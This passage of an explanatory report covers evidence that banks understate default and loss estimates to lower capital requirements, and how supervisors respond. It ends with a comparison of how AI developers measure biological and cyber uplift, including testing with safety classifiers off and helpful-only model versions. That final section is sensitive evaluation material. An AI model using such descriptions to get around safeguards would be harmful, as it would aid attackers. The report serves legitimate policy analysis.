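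Mariathasan and Merrouche concluded that manipulation was the only one of the four explanations that could account for all their results, but they could not completely rule out the others. *Do European banks manipulate risk weights?* (2018) similarly argues that the limits of their data and the before-and-after comparison kept Mariathasan and Merrouche from fully separating the four. The 2018 paper compares risk weights on loans in good standing at 121 euro-area banks at the end of 2013, after allowing for the share of each bank's loans in default. Banks that used the IRB approach for more of their lending had lower risk weights. The effect came mainly from the advanced version of the approach, and from loans to companies and households in the bank's home country.

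The 2018 paper goes too far in treating this as proof of manipulation. The standardised approach applies crude weights that are often high for good borrowers. If the IRB approach gives lower weights to borrowers with the same default record, the standardised weights may be too high. But this explanation fits less well with the finding that the effect was significant only where supervisors were less independent.

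The 2018 paper also found that the effect was stronger among well-capitalised banks, the opposite of what Mariathasan and Merrouche had found. The results may differ because the studies measured capital differently. The 2018 paper sorted banks by the ratio of capital to RWA, a ratio that leniency increases. A bank with capital of 10 and true RWA of 100 has a ratio of 10%, but if it reports RWA of 80, its ratio rises to 12.5% and it looks better capitalised than it is. Mariathasan and Merrouche divided capital by total assets, which a bank cannot reduce by lowering its PDs. When the 2018 paper used a similar unweighted ratio in another test, banks with less capital did have lower risk weights.

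Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Roots of Internal Credit Risk Models*, followed 52 listed banks that adopted the IRB approach, from 14 European countries. The banks' average risk weight, measured as RWA over total assets, fell from 49.8% in 2007 to 35.5% in 2019. In countries with lax regulation, the ratio dropped markedly when banks switched to IRB and then kept falling. Where supervision was strict, it stayed roughly level and even rose when the rules tightened.

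Böhnke and colleagues thought that banks had probably first switched the portfolios on which they expected to save the most capital. This could explain a steep initial fall even if the estimates were unbiased, because the portfolios switched first would be those the old rules had overcharged.

### Several banks, one borrower

A more direct way to hold true risk constant is to compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan. Since 2009, the biggest banks have reported their internal estimates for such loans to regulators every quarter. Plosser and Santos used these reports to study 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, covering 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers. They compared each bank's PD for a loan with the median PD among the reporting banks that shared it.

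Some banks' PDs were consistently low and others' consistently high. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs, by about 0.07 percentage points relative to the median for each percentage point less in their Tier 1 capital ratio. Across whole portfolios, average PDs at low-capital and high-capital banks differed by up to about one percentage point, which could change RWA by a third for a typical loan.

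Estimates of LGD showed no link to capital, which is surprising because banks in the Basel Committee's common-portfolio exercise disagreed more about LGD than about PD. The estimate banks disagree about most is evidently not always the one that follows incentives. Plosser and Santos suggested that PD models draw on data about far more firms than LGD models do, so PD modellers have more freedom in choosing what to include. They also thought that a cut in PD attracts less attention. A bank would have to cut its LGD from 36% to 12% to lower RWA as much as it would by cutting PD from 1.5% to 0.5%.

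Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations:

- A bank with a relaxed attitude to risk might choose to hold little capital and also sincerely believe that its borrowers are safe. But the link held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so a bank's PDs tended to be lower when its own capital ratio was lower. A lasting attitude cannot explain that.
- A badly run bank might have both little capital and poor models. Poor models should err in both directions, however, and these banks erred towards low PDs.
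- A bank might join only the loans that it considers safer than other banks do, so that its PDs look low for the loans it holds. The link survived after the researchers allowed for how selective each bank was. It was even stronger among the lead banks on new loans, which have other reasons to take part.

Lenient estimates also push up a bank's capital ratio, and this would tend to hide the link rather than create it.

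The pattern was stronger for large loans and for private companies, about which outsiders know little. Plosser and Santos also found it stronger for riskier borrowers. They explained that banks need a bigger cut in a high PD to save the same amount of capital. This last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured deviations in percentage points, and disagreements about a PD of 5% are naturally larger in points than disagreements about a PD of 0.1%.

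Low-capital banks may still have been sincerely optimistic, and loan prices offer a way to check. A bank that believes a borrower is safe should be willing to lend to it at a low rate, whereas a bank that knows the risk but reports a low PD should charge for the risk. Among the eight banks for which Plosser and Santos had enough price data, those with less capital charged more interest per unit of reported PD, and their PDs explained less of the variation in their interest rates. This suggests they knew things about borrowers that they had not put into their PDs. But the lead bank on a syndicated loan has to offer a rate that the other lenders will accept, so a sincerely optimistic bank would also seem to charge a lot for the risk it reported.

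Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, had better price evidence. German banks could adopt the IRB approach from 2007, but supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time. Until a portfolio was approved, the bank estimated its PDs but did not use them to set capital. The researchers could therefore find companies that had borrowed from two banks, where a low PD reduced one bank's capital requirement but did not yet affect the other's.

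Both banks were estimating the same company's probability of default (PD) within a year, so their PDs should have been similar, but the PDs that determined capital were systematically lower. Across portfolios that had moved to the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, actual default rates exceeded PDs by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The gap appeared in every year up to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, so the business cycle is unlikely to be the cause.

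The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower PDs, even when the borrower was the same. A sincerely optimistic lender would have no reason to do this. This is some of the best evidence that some of the leniency was deliberate, or at least that the people who set prices knew more than the PDs reflected.

The higher rates could have other causes. One bank may have had more bargaining power over the company, or its loan may have had less collateral or a longer term. To address the first possibility, Behn and colleagues used the fact that, under the Basel formula, a small cut in PD saves much more capital when the PD is already low. The difference between the two groups of loans was largest for low PDs, where banks gain most from misreporting. Bargaining power alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

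Banks had to move whole portfolios to the new approach, not individual loans, in an order they had set years in advance, and they could not move them back. According to Behn and colleagues, banks began with the portfolios for which they had the most data and expertise. If so, the approved models should have been more accurate than the others, which makes their poor performance more striking. It would be less striking if, as Böhnke and colleagues think, banks started where they would save the most capital.

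The German and American studies also make conflicting assumptions about banks awaiting approval. Behn and colleagues treated these banks' PDs as a fair comparison because they did not yet affect capital. Plosser and Santos included such banks in their sample and argued that the banks already had a reason to develop models that would give low results later. If Plosser and Santos are right, the German comparison group was somewhat lenient too, and the gap between the two groups understates the effect.

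In trading, supervisors can check estimates much sooner, because banks report a loss that they expect to exceed only rarely, often on one day in a hundred. A bank whose estimate is right should exceed it on two or three days a year. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2014) uses the frequency of such days. Counting them tests the estimate against outcomes rather than against other banks' estimates, so it can detect leniency that all banks share. But these losses cluster in market crises, when even an honest bank may have many in a few weeks.

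### Findings more favourable to banks

An earlier study of American syndicated loans, Firestone and Rezende's *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013), was less alarming. It compared the estimates of nine large banks for loans that more than one of them had rated. PDs differed substantially, but only a few of the banks deviated systematically from the others. This is compatible with Plosser and Santos's results, since a link between capital and PDs across 15 banks could come mostly from a handful of them, although they reported that the link survived the removal of any single bank.

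*The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights and the Role of Internal Ratings* (Bruno, Corielli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether risk weights contain useful information. It compares European banks' ratios of risk-weighted assets to total assets with the volatility of the banks' assets, estimated from share prices. Investors have their own money at stake and no interest in lowering a bank's capital requirement.

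Across all banks, risk weights and asset volatility were unrelated. But among banks that used internal models, those with higher risk weights also had more volatile assets. The link was strongest where banks used the advanced IRB approach for corporate lending, and it persisted among relatively weakly capitalised banks and during the financial crisis. If manipulation had made internal estimates meaningless, the link should have been weakest in these cases.

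This is good evidence that internal models help tell riskier banks from safer ones, but it doesn't show that the models' estimates are high enough. If every bank using internal models cut its risk weights by a fifth, the ranking and the link to volatility would remain. Bruno and colleagues accept that internal models may lower average risk weights while making them more informative. Internal models could therefore rank banks sensibly even with the leniency that Behn and colleagues found in Germany.

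### Two PDs from the same bank

Supervisors in the EU can now also compare two sets of PDs from the same bank. Banks estimate PDs under the accounting standard IFRS 9 to set money aside for expected losses, and they use regulatory PDs to calculate capital. In its 2026 report, the EBA compared the two for the same banks and classes of lending. It divided the accounting PD by the regulatory PD, so a ratio below 100% means the accounting PD is lower.

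| Type of lending (advanced IRB) | Banks | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 42 | 56% | 81% | 112% |
| Mortgages | 63 | 44% | 63% | 91% |
| Credit cards and similar | 29 | 51% | 90% | 111% |

The extra caution built into the capital rules can by itself explain why accounting PDs were usually lower than capital PDs, so the gap doesn't show that banks were being cautious about capital. A bank with a best estimate of 0.8% might add a margin and report 1.0% for capital while using 0.8% in its accounts, a ratio of 80%. If the best estimate should have been 1.2%, the ratio would still be 80%, because the same mistake affects both figures.

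The comparison also lacks an advantage of loan prices, which is that a bank loses money if it charges too little for risk and so has a reason to price accurately. A low accounting PD instead raises reported profit. Banks therefore have an incentive to understate both of the estimates that the EBA compared, and a bank that does so can still have an unremarkable ratio between them.

About a quarter of the banks, by the EBA's count, have accounting PDs above their regulatory PDs, and these banks are more interesting to a supervisor. Their regulatory estimates are lower even though the rules require extra caution in them. The EBA suggested that accounting PDs respond more to current economic conditions, while regulatory PDs should stay stable over the cycle. In a bad year, an honest bank could easily have an accounting PD of 1.5% and a regulatory PD of 1.0%. The gap is harder to justify if a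 bank's accounting PD stays higher for many years, in booms as well as recessions.

The gap is larger for LGDs, especially for mortgages, where the median accounting LGD was half the regulatory one. Regulatory LGDs must reflect downturn conditions and are subject to a 10% minimum for mortgages, so even an honest bank would have a gap.

Accounting PDs also varied more from bank to bank than regulatory PDs in most classes. In corporate lending under the advanced approach, the standard deviation was 74% of the average for accounting PDs and 40% for regulatory ones. The EBA attributed this partly to the lack of minimum values and partly to the wide range of methods banks use for accounting. Banks' estimates can evidently differ widely even when they don't determine the capital requirement, so a wide spread in regulatory PDs is poor evidence of gaming.

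### From a pattern to a particular bank

The American and German studies make it likely that some banks lowered their PDs to reduce their capital requirements. The studies covered different countries, used different measures of incentive and held the borrower constant, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain both results. They are much weaker evidence about any particular bank.

Suppose 30 of 100 banks are weakly capitalised, and 12 of those 30 are lenient, compared with 7 of the other 70. Leniency is four times as common among the weak banks, so a researcher with good data would find a strong link between low capital and leniency. But a supervisor who treated low capital as proof of leniency would wrongly accuse 18 of the 30 weak banks and miss 7 of the 19 lenient ones.

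The observed link between low capital and low PDs is also loose. In the American data, capital, size, profitability, nationality and the date together explained about a third of the variation in how far banks' average PDs deviated from the median. A capital ratio three points lower would predict PDs about 0.2 percentage points lower, while average deviations for individual banks ranged from 0.32 points below the median to 0.47 above it. A bank's estimates can differ widely from its peers' for many reasons unrelated to its capital, including better information about its borrowers.

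The studies can help a supervisor decide where to look first. A weakly capitalised bank with low PDs for large loans to private companies deserves an early visit, particularly if it charges those companies high interest rates. To establish that the bank chose its model because it gave low estimates, she would need to know which other models it had built and when. A memo that ranks five candidate models by the capital they save would be much stronger evidence than the bank's capital ratio.

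## How supervisors rule on an outlying bank, and what they do when they cannot tell

A supervisor usually has only an estimate that looks low, not a memo showing that the bank ranked models by the capital they save. She can inspect the bank's data and methods and order it to explain its choices. If she still can't tell whether the estimate is too low, she can rely on rules that apply to every bank, whether or not its estimates are too low.

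### From a low number to a finding

Bank H, an invented lender, has an average PD of 0.90% for ordinary companies (neither small firms nor very large ones). According to the EBA's 2026 report, the median for banks on the advanced approach was 1.73% at the end of 2024, and only a tenth of them were below 0.94%. Bank H is an outlier, so its supervisor has to find out why.

The bank tells its supervisor that its customers are unusually safe. Its records seem to support this, since 90 of its 10,000 customers default in an average year, which matches its estimated probability of default (PD) of 0.9%. The supervisor still sends inspectors, who find that 2,000 of the customers have neither a loan nor a credit line. None of these has ever defaulted, so the bank should have divided by 8,000, which gives 1.13%. Comparing the PD with the actual default rate had not exposed the mistake, because the bank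 used the same wrong total to calculate both.

The inspectors also find that Bank H averaged only years without a recession. Including the last recession would raise the average to 1.40%. The bank says it no longer lends to the kind of firm that failed then, and the inspectors aren't sure whether to believe it.

| Part of the gap between 0.90% and the median | Percentage points | What the supervisor knows |
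|---|---|---|
| Customers who owe nothing | 0.23 | The bank made an error |
| The missing recession | 0.27 | The bank may have a good reason |
| Remainder | 0.33 | Customers may be safer, or the inspectors may have missed something |

The European Central Bank (ECB) grades its responses to problems like these. According to its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), some banks counted customers with no commitments, and the ECB ordered them to change the calculation. If a bank can't justify the years it averaged, the ECB orders it to change or explain them. If the choice looks reasonable but the reasons are badly documented, the bank only has to supply the missing analysis.

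Banks need time to rebuild a model, and most of the ECB's orders gave them at least a year. So when the ECB saw that a bank was clearly underestimating its capital requirement, it also imposed a limitation, a temporary restriction or correction. Bank H, for example, might have to multiply its PDs by 1.25 until it fixes its customer count.

An order to change an estimate or explain it is useful when the supervisor is in doubt, because the bank has to produce the evidence. Under Article 78 she has a duty to correct an underestimate only if she can clearly identify it. But a bank needs permission to use its own estimates, and it can lose that permission if it doesn't comply with her orders.

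Some methods that break banking rules could be defended elsewhere. EU rules require a bank to average its yearly default rates, giving each year equal weight. In several inspections, the ECB found that banks had instead divided their total defaults by their total borrowers over the whole period. In the ECB's example, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 in seven years while its default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The correct average is 3.1%, but the banks' method gives 2.7% because the later years have more borrowers and lower default rates. A statistician who thought that the true rate had never changed might prefer that method, but the bank still has to abandon it, and the inspector doesn't need to ask why the bank chose it.

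### What inspectors learned in 2013

Staff from the Basel Committee visited 12 of the 32 banks in its common-portfolio exercise. These 12 came from nine jurisdictions, and their results ranged from well above the benchmark to well below it. The staff found that the banks' data sets differed widely in breadth and depth. The banks also differed in how they counted the costs of recovering a debt, the discount rate they applied and the time they allowed for recovery.

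Sparse data and banks' expert adjustments for it explained some of the outliers, and neither is evidence of leniency. Small differences in method can also make a bank stand out. The Committee calculated that if a bank's PDs differ from the benchmark by half a rating grade and its LGDs by 4 percentage points, a 10% capital ratio will change by about 0.6 percentage points. About half of the 32 banks were closer to the benchmark than that.

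The Committee explained where differences came from but did not publish a verdict on any bank, which was consistent with its warning that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong. Some banks were already changing their models by then, so a verdict might have applied to estimates that were about to be replaced.

### The verdicts published in 2026

European supervisors reach verdicts on individual banks. They completed a questionnaire on each of 87 institutions for the latest benchmarking exercise, and the EBA published the results in June 2026.

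| Supervisors' assessment | Share of estimates |
|---|---|
| Adequate | Almost 50% on average |
| Low without justification | Typically 10–13% in several types of lending |
| High without justification | Rarely above 5% |

The three groups make up about two thirds of the estimates. Many of the rest presumably differ from the benchmark for reasons the supervisor accepted.

Supervisors don't know the true risk either, so they reach these verdicts without comparing estimates with it. When a supervisor calls an estimate adequate, she is saying that its distance from the benchmark is acceptable given what she knows about the bank. Leniency that all banks share will therefore pass as adequate. The shares are also based on the number of estimates, so they don't show how much capital is missing. A supervisor who helped shape or approved a bank's model may be reluctant to call it unjustified.

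Supervisors find at least twice as many unjustified low estimates as unjustified high ones. Leniency is a plausible reason, but the pattern could arise without it. Supervisors must by law act on underestimates but need not act on overestimates, so they have more reason to look for low estimates. A bank with a high estimate can also usually justify it by the margins of caution that the rules require. Even so, 10–13% is probably the best official figure for how common unwarranted leniency is, because it comes from people with access to the banks' files.

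In 49% of responses, supervisors said they had not used the benchmarks to identify new potential underestimates. The EBA explained that in many cases supervisors were already dealing with the underestimates. This is plausible, since many banks were rebuilding their models at the time, but a supervisor who had ignored the benchmarks could have given the same answer. Another 23% of responses described secondary uses of the data, so at most 28% could have reported that the benchmarks helped identify a new potential underestimate.

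### The European Central Bank's review of internal models

The largest attempt to judge banks' models by inspection is the ECB's Targeted Review of Internal Models, or TRIM, which began in 2016. Inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. The ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* lists 161 on credit risk, 31 on trading risk and 8 on the risk that the other party to a derivative contract fails. The ECB could not inspect every credit risk model, so it chose the most important ones.

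The inspectors made more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. In lending to households and small firms, 95% of the investigations that covered LGD produced at least one severe finding about it, compared with 67% for PD. In low-default portfolios, 96% of investigations produced a severe finding about PD or LGD. But in more than 70% of investigations into household and small-firm PDs, inspectors made no severe finding about how the bank calculated its default rates. Banks could mostly count defaults correctly but had more trouble deciding which defaults and recoveries were relevant and what to infer from them.

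The number of findings does not measure leniency. The ECB said some arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently in the past, or because nobody had explained the rules clearly. Others concerned banks that had departed from EBA provisions still in draft.

The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, some of which it was still issuing when it published its report. Of these, 74% contained at least one limitation. The ECB estimated that the limitations and the model changes it approved would together add 12%, or about €275 billion, to the RWA that the inspected models covered. The banks' ratios of common equity (the most loss-absorbing capital) to RWA fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points and a median of 0.51, so a few banks' ratios fell much more than most.

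In its press release, the ECB (2021) said RWA rose because the banks held more risks than they had estimated. Its own report supports a weaker claim. For some low-default portfolios, inspectors seriously doubted a bank's LGDs but could not reliably calculate the error. The ECB then set a minimum equal to the LGD that the foundation approach prescribes, which was 45% for ordinary unsecured loans. If one of these banks had reported 30%, its RWA on those loans rose by half, although nobody had shown that its true LGD was above 30%. The €275 billion increase therefore includes both corrections for errors inspectors measured and precautionary increases where they could not measure the error.

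The figure also leaves out the effects of most of the ECB's orders, which depend on how each bank chooses to comply. And because the ECB picked the models it thought contributed most to unwarranted differences, the 12% can't be applied to banks' other models.

The ECB calculated that its measures considerably narrowed the spread of LGDs for large companies and financial institutions. Its simulation assumed an average LGD of 45% for the unsecured loans that received a minimum. Part of the narrowing is therefore arithmetic, since applying any single number across banks would reduce the spread.

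For trading risk, the ECB raised capital requirements for banks with weak models without deciding how wrong the models were. A bank's requirement for this risk depends on the loss that it expects to exceed only rarely, multiplied by at least 3. The ECB added to the multiplier according to the number and severity of findings that the bank had not yet fixed. The average addition was 0.63, which raises that part of the requirement by 21%. The ECB also rewarded some banks for having better models, and eight of the 30 banks had a lower multiplier than before.

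### Measures that need no verdict

Rules that restrict every bank's estimates have some advantages over inspection. They apply whether a low estimate comes from gaming, honest bias or a defensible choice, so a supervisor doesn't have to determine which it is. They also cost less than sending inspectors to 65 banks, and a minimum value can correct leniency that all banks share.

The Basel Committee set out most of the options and their drawbacks in 2013. Standard rules leave less room for differences in banks' appetite for risk and in local practice, and weaken the incentive to measure risk better.

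Harmonising definitions is the mildest measure. In 2016 the EBA began a repair programme for IRB models to make banks estimate PD and LGD in similar ways. It covers the definition of default, the calculation of long-run averages, the treatment of downturns and the recognition of guarantees and collateral. For example, the EBA's guidelines fix the discount rate for recoveries at a market interest rate plus 5 percentage points. This stops banks with the same recoveries from reaching different LGDs by choosing different rates, but if 5 points is too high or too low, every bank's LGD will be wrong in the same direction.

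Banks were supposed to comply with most of the programme by January 2022. The EBA reported that many important models broadly complied by September 2025, but that some portfolios would not do so until 2026. It cautioned that this makes recent changes in the dispersion of estimates hard to interpret.

Margins of conservatism can compensate for thin evidence. Suppose a bank has followed 1,000 companies for five years and seen 50 defaults, a rate of 1% a year. If it wants to be 95% sure that the true PD is no higher than its estimate, it should report about 1.23%, assuming companies default independently. With ten times as many companies and defaults, 1.07% would be enough. A bank with little evidence therefore needs more capital, and the supervisor doesn't have to decide whether luck kept its past defaults low.

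The margin is itself a modelling choice, though. If the bank with 1,000 companies settles for being 75% sure, it will report 1.09%. A margin for random error also doesn't help if the bank left out the recession, because the bank adds the margin to the wrong number.

Input floors are minimum values for the estimates themselves. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms set the PD floor at 0.05% and, under the advanced approach, an LGD floor of 25% for unsecured loans to companies. A bank that estimates an LGD of 15% on such loans must use 25%, which raises its capital requirement by two thirds. But a lenient bank that cuts its LGD from 45% to 30% stays above the floor, and its requirement falls by a third.

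A higher floor limits leniency but makes less allowance for loans that really are safe. In the EU, the LGD floor for mortgages was 10% on average across a bank's portfolio. The EBA's comparison with banks' accounts suggests that many banks would have had LGDs below 10% without it. The new floor is 5%, but it applies to each loan. For a mortgage with a PD of 1%, the risk weight is 12.5% at an LGD of 10% and 6.3% at an LGD of 5%.

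The 2017 reforms go further for borrowers that rarely default, and no longer let banks use their own LGDs for large companies or other banks. This removes the estimate that banks disagreed about most when they assessed the same borrowers in 2013. However, a bank with good evidence of high recoveries gets no credit for it, except through the rules on collateral. The EBA found that lending under the foundation approach, which does not use banks' own LGDs, increased materially from the start of 2025, when the EU adopted the reforms.

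### The output floor

Input floors and fixed LGDs still leave a bank many ways to arrive at low RWA. The output floor limits the total. A bank calculates its RWA twice, once with its own estimates and once with the standardised approach, and uses whichever is higher of

RWA from its own estimates, or 72.5% × RWA under the standardised approach

Three hypothetical banks lend only to companies without a credit agency rating, whose loans usually carry a standardised risk weight of 100%. The loans have a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and 2.5 years left to maturity.

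| | True PD | Reported PD | Risk weight from own estimates | Risk weight after the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank J | 1.0% | 1.0% | 92.32% | 92.32% |
| Bank K | 1.0% | 0.5% | 69.61% | 72.50% |
| Bank L | 0.1% | 0.1% | 29.65% | 72.50% |

The floor adds less than 3 points to the lenient bank's risk weight but almost 43 points to Bank L's, although Bank L is honest and has very safe borrowers. Banks K and L end up with the same requirement even though defaults are ten times as likely at Bank K. Bank L could also replace its borrowers with companies that have a PD of 0.5% and charge them more interest, without needing extra capital. The floor makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk, and this loss is greatest for the banks with the safest loans.

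On the other hand, the floor means that Bank K can no longer gain anything by cutting its PD to 0.3%. An outsider who trusts none of the three PDs still knows that no bank can reduce its RWA below 72.5% of a figure it has little influence over. The floor is less crude for a bank with many kinds of loans than in this example, because it applies only to the bank's total. It is also lower for companies with good credit ratings, whose standardised weights can be 50% or less.

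### Where the rules stand at the end of 2026

The EU has applied its version of the 2017 reforms since January 2025. It is phasing in the output floor, from 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026 to 72.5% in 2030. Some low-risk mortgages and loans to unrated companies get easier treatment in the floor calculation until the end of 2032. An EU bank's own estimates therefore have more influence on its capital requirement now than they will in 2030.

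The UK has postponed its version several times and is due to apply it from 1 January 2027, with the full output floor in 2030. The UK's IRB banks remain under the older rules until the new ones take effect.

The largest US banks already face a stricter rule than the output floor. They calculate their capital ratios with both their own models and the standardised approach, and the more demanding result applies. This is roughly equivalent to an output floor of 100%.

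In March 2026, US regulators proposed to drop the model-based calculation. The largest banks would use a single, more detailed standardised approach, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. They would no longer use their own PDs or LGDs to set capital for credit risk, so US supervisors would not have to decide whether those estimates were too low. Some modelling would remain in trading, where Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) describes a more restrictive mix of models and standard rules.

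Taking away banks' models doesn't necessarily raise their capital requirements. The proposals as a whole would reduce the common equity that the largest banks must hold by an estimated 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight. The effect depends on where regulators set the standard weights, and banks can lobby over those as well.

The US Basel III proposal set no compliance date for banks. In May, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources to prepare without one. The rules were still not final on 1 December, when *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to complete them.

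## What AI developers disagree about: uplift, severity and likelihood

Banking rules define what a probability of default (PD) measures, though banks may disagree about its size. AI developers each decide for themselves what counts as help, how much harm matters and how sure they need to be. Two developers could therefore run the same tests on the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

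### Uplift compared with what, and for whom

How much uplift a developer finds depends on what people without the model can use instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the baseline at unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. These baselines are similar, but neither reflects the AI tools people already have when a new model is released.

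In an invented example, 2 people in 100 could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 7 with last year's chatbots and 8 with the new model. The uplift is six percentage points against the 2021 baseline and one point against the recent one. A developer who always used last year's chatbots as the baseline could release one model after another, each adding a point, and never find much uplift. Keeping the 2021 baseline prevents this, but it also counts help that people can already get elsewhere as uplift from the new model. Google DeepMind uses both comparisons. It first measures capability against a world without generative AI, then takes other companies' public models into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

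Developers also have different users in mind. OpenAI's lower biological level concerns "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's is similar, and *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of its policy, gives undergraduate science degrees as an example. Google DeepMind's level concerns "low to medium resourced actors", which specifies their resources but not their knowledge.

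Estimated uplift can be positive or negative depending on which users are considered. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that the model might save time for technically trained users. For people with less training, its value was minimal and sometimes negative, because its answers lacked detail and novelty compared with open sources.

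Developers agree more about safeguards, since they generally ask what a model could do without them. But testers can remove safeguards to different degrees. They can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests, though the model may still refuse some requests because of its training. Or they can test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Testing the helpful-only version should find at least as much uplift, and it better reflects what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

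### One trial and two readings

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices.

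Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone and without a teacher on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff graded the results without knowing which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of the three core tasks as its main outcome.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). So few succeeded that this comparison is weak evidence either way, and the researchers also analysed the data in other ways.

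| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (registered main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A "typical" task, from a model that pools all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. The two upper limits match by coincidence, since the methods differ. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled model after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished. They also found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

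A developer who wants to show that its models add little risk can cite this trial honestly. The prespecified outcome showed no benefit, and the pooled estimate probably rules out an effect much larger than 2.6-fold. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI group became less convinced between weeks two and eight that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

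The same trial can also support a developer who thinks models of this kind are dangerous. The team calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both figures were far too high, which shows that the forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks were. But the trial doesn't rule out their estimate of uplift, because the ratio between the two figures, 2.25, lies inside both of the intervals above.

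The uplift estimate also depends on the endpoint. Modelling an attack as a chain of three independent steps, each 1.4 times as likely to succeed with AI, gives an uplift of 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7, for the whole chain, but nobody has shown that the steps are independent. Measuring only the finished sequence in this trial gives 0.79, but that figure depends on nine people.

Both readings are reasonable, because preferring the registered outcome protects against picking a flattering analysis afterwards, while pooling the tasks uses evidence that a pass-or-fail measure throws away. Hong and colleagues lean towards a modest benefit. They do not claim that participants could have carried out such a project unaided, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because specialised biology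 models have appeared since the trial and novices' ability to get help from AI will probably change. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so more practised users might have got more out of the same models.

In November 2025 Google DeepMind considered preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial when it judged Gemini 3 Pro. The trial it described matches this one, with novice participants, an internet-only control group and funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The participants had used an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind acknowledged this and still found the results a useful signal. That is reasonable if the newer model is only slightly better at such tasks, but no trial has tested whether it is.

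### What developers measure themselves

Most developers' evidence on uplift comes from written work. Anthropic has run several uplift trials, including one in virology for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *Section 2*, an online summary of those evaluations, reports average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the group with the most capable version of the system. The second score is 2.5 times the first, which is close to the top of the range in Hong and colleagues' trial.

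| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic's virology trial | Google DeepMind's expert testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Internet with AI blocked | A control group and an earlier Claude model | A written summary of what the internet offers |
| Endpoint | Completed laboratory tasks | A score and a count of critical failures | Experts' judgment of the extra help |
| Result | 0.79 for the core tasks, about 1.4 for a typical task | 0.27 against 0.68; 6.6 critical failures against 4.3 | "Minimal" uplift, mostly saved time |

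Some of the gap between 2.5 and 1.4 may be real, since Anthropic tested a newer and stronger model. The difference in endpoints probably explains much of it too. A score rises with every improvement, even one that doesn't turn failure into success. People with Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical failures on average, so if "critical failure" means what it appears to mean, the typical participant's work would not have succeeded, although it scored more than twice as well.

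The two results from Anthropic's trial also use different comparisons. The drop from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 is relative to people who had Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model, while the scores are relative to a control group. Either is a fair way to describe the new model, but only the comparison with a control group measures uplift in the sense that OpenAI and Google DeepMind use.

In Google DeepMind's expert testing, experts question the model about each stage of a scenario and judge whether its answers would help a particular kind of attacker more than the web does. This is cheap and can cover chemical, radiological and nuclear scenarios that no laboratory trial could. But because no novice attempts the tasks, the experts have to imagine what a novice would fail to understand, and they may be poor at this. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the expert consultants and pilot tests had suggested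 the work would be much easier for novices than it was.

Developers also use tests that the model takes alone. On a virology troubleshooting test, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 and human experts scored 0.221. But earlier models that also did well on such tests hardly changed how many novices finished their laboratory tasks. Google DeepMind treats these tests as weak evidence because the knowledge they cover is necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

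For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind measures how much AI reduces the cost of an attack instead of how much uplift it gives a person. Its staff and outside specialists studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final action. They estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. If a phase cost $100,000 and AI could do half of it for almost nothing, the attacker would save about $50,000. The company used these estimates to interpret its models' scores on security challenges.

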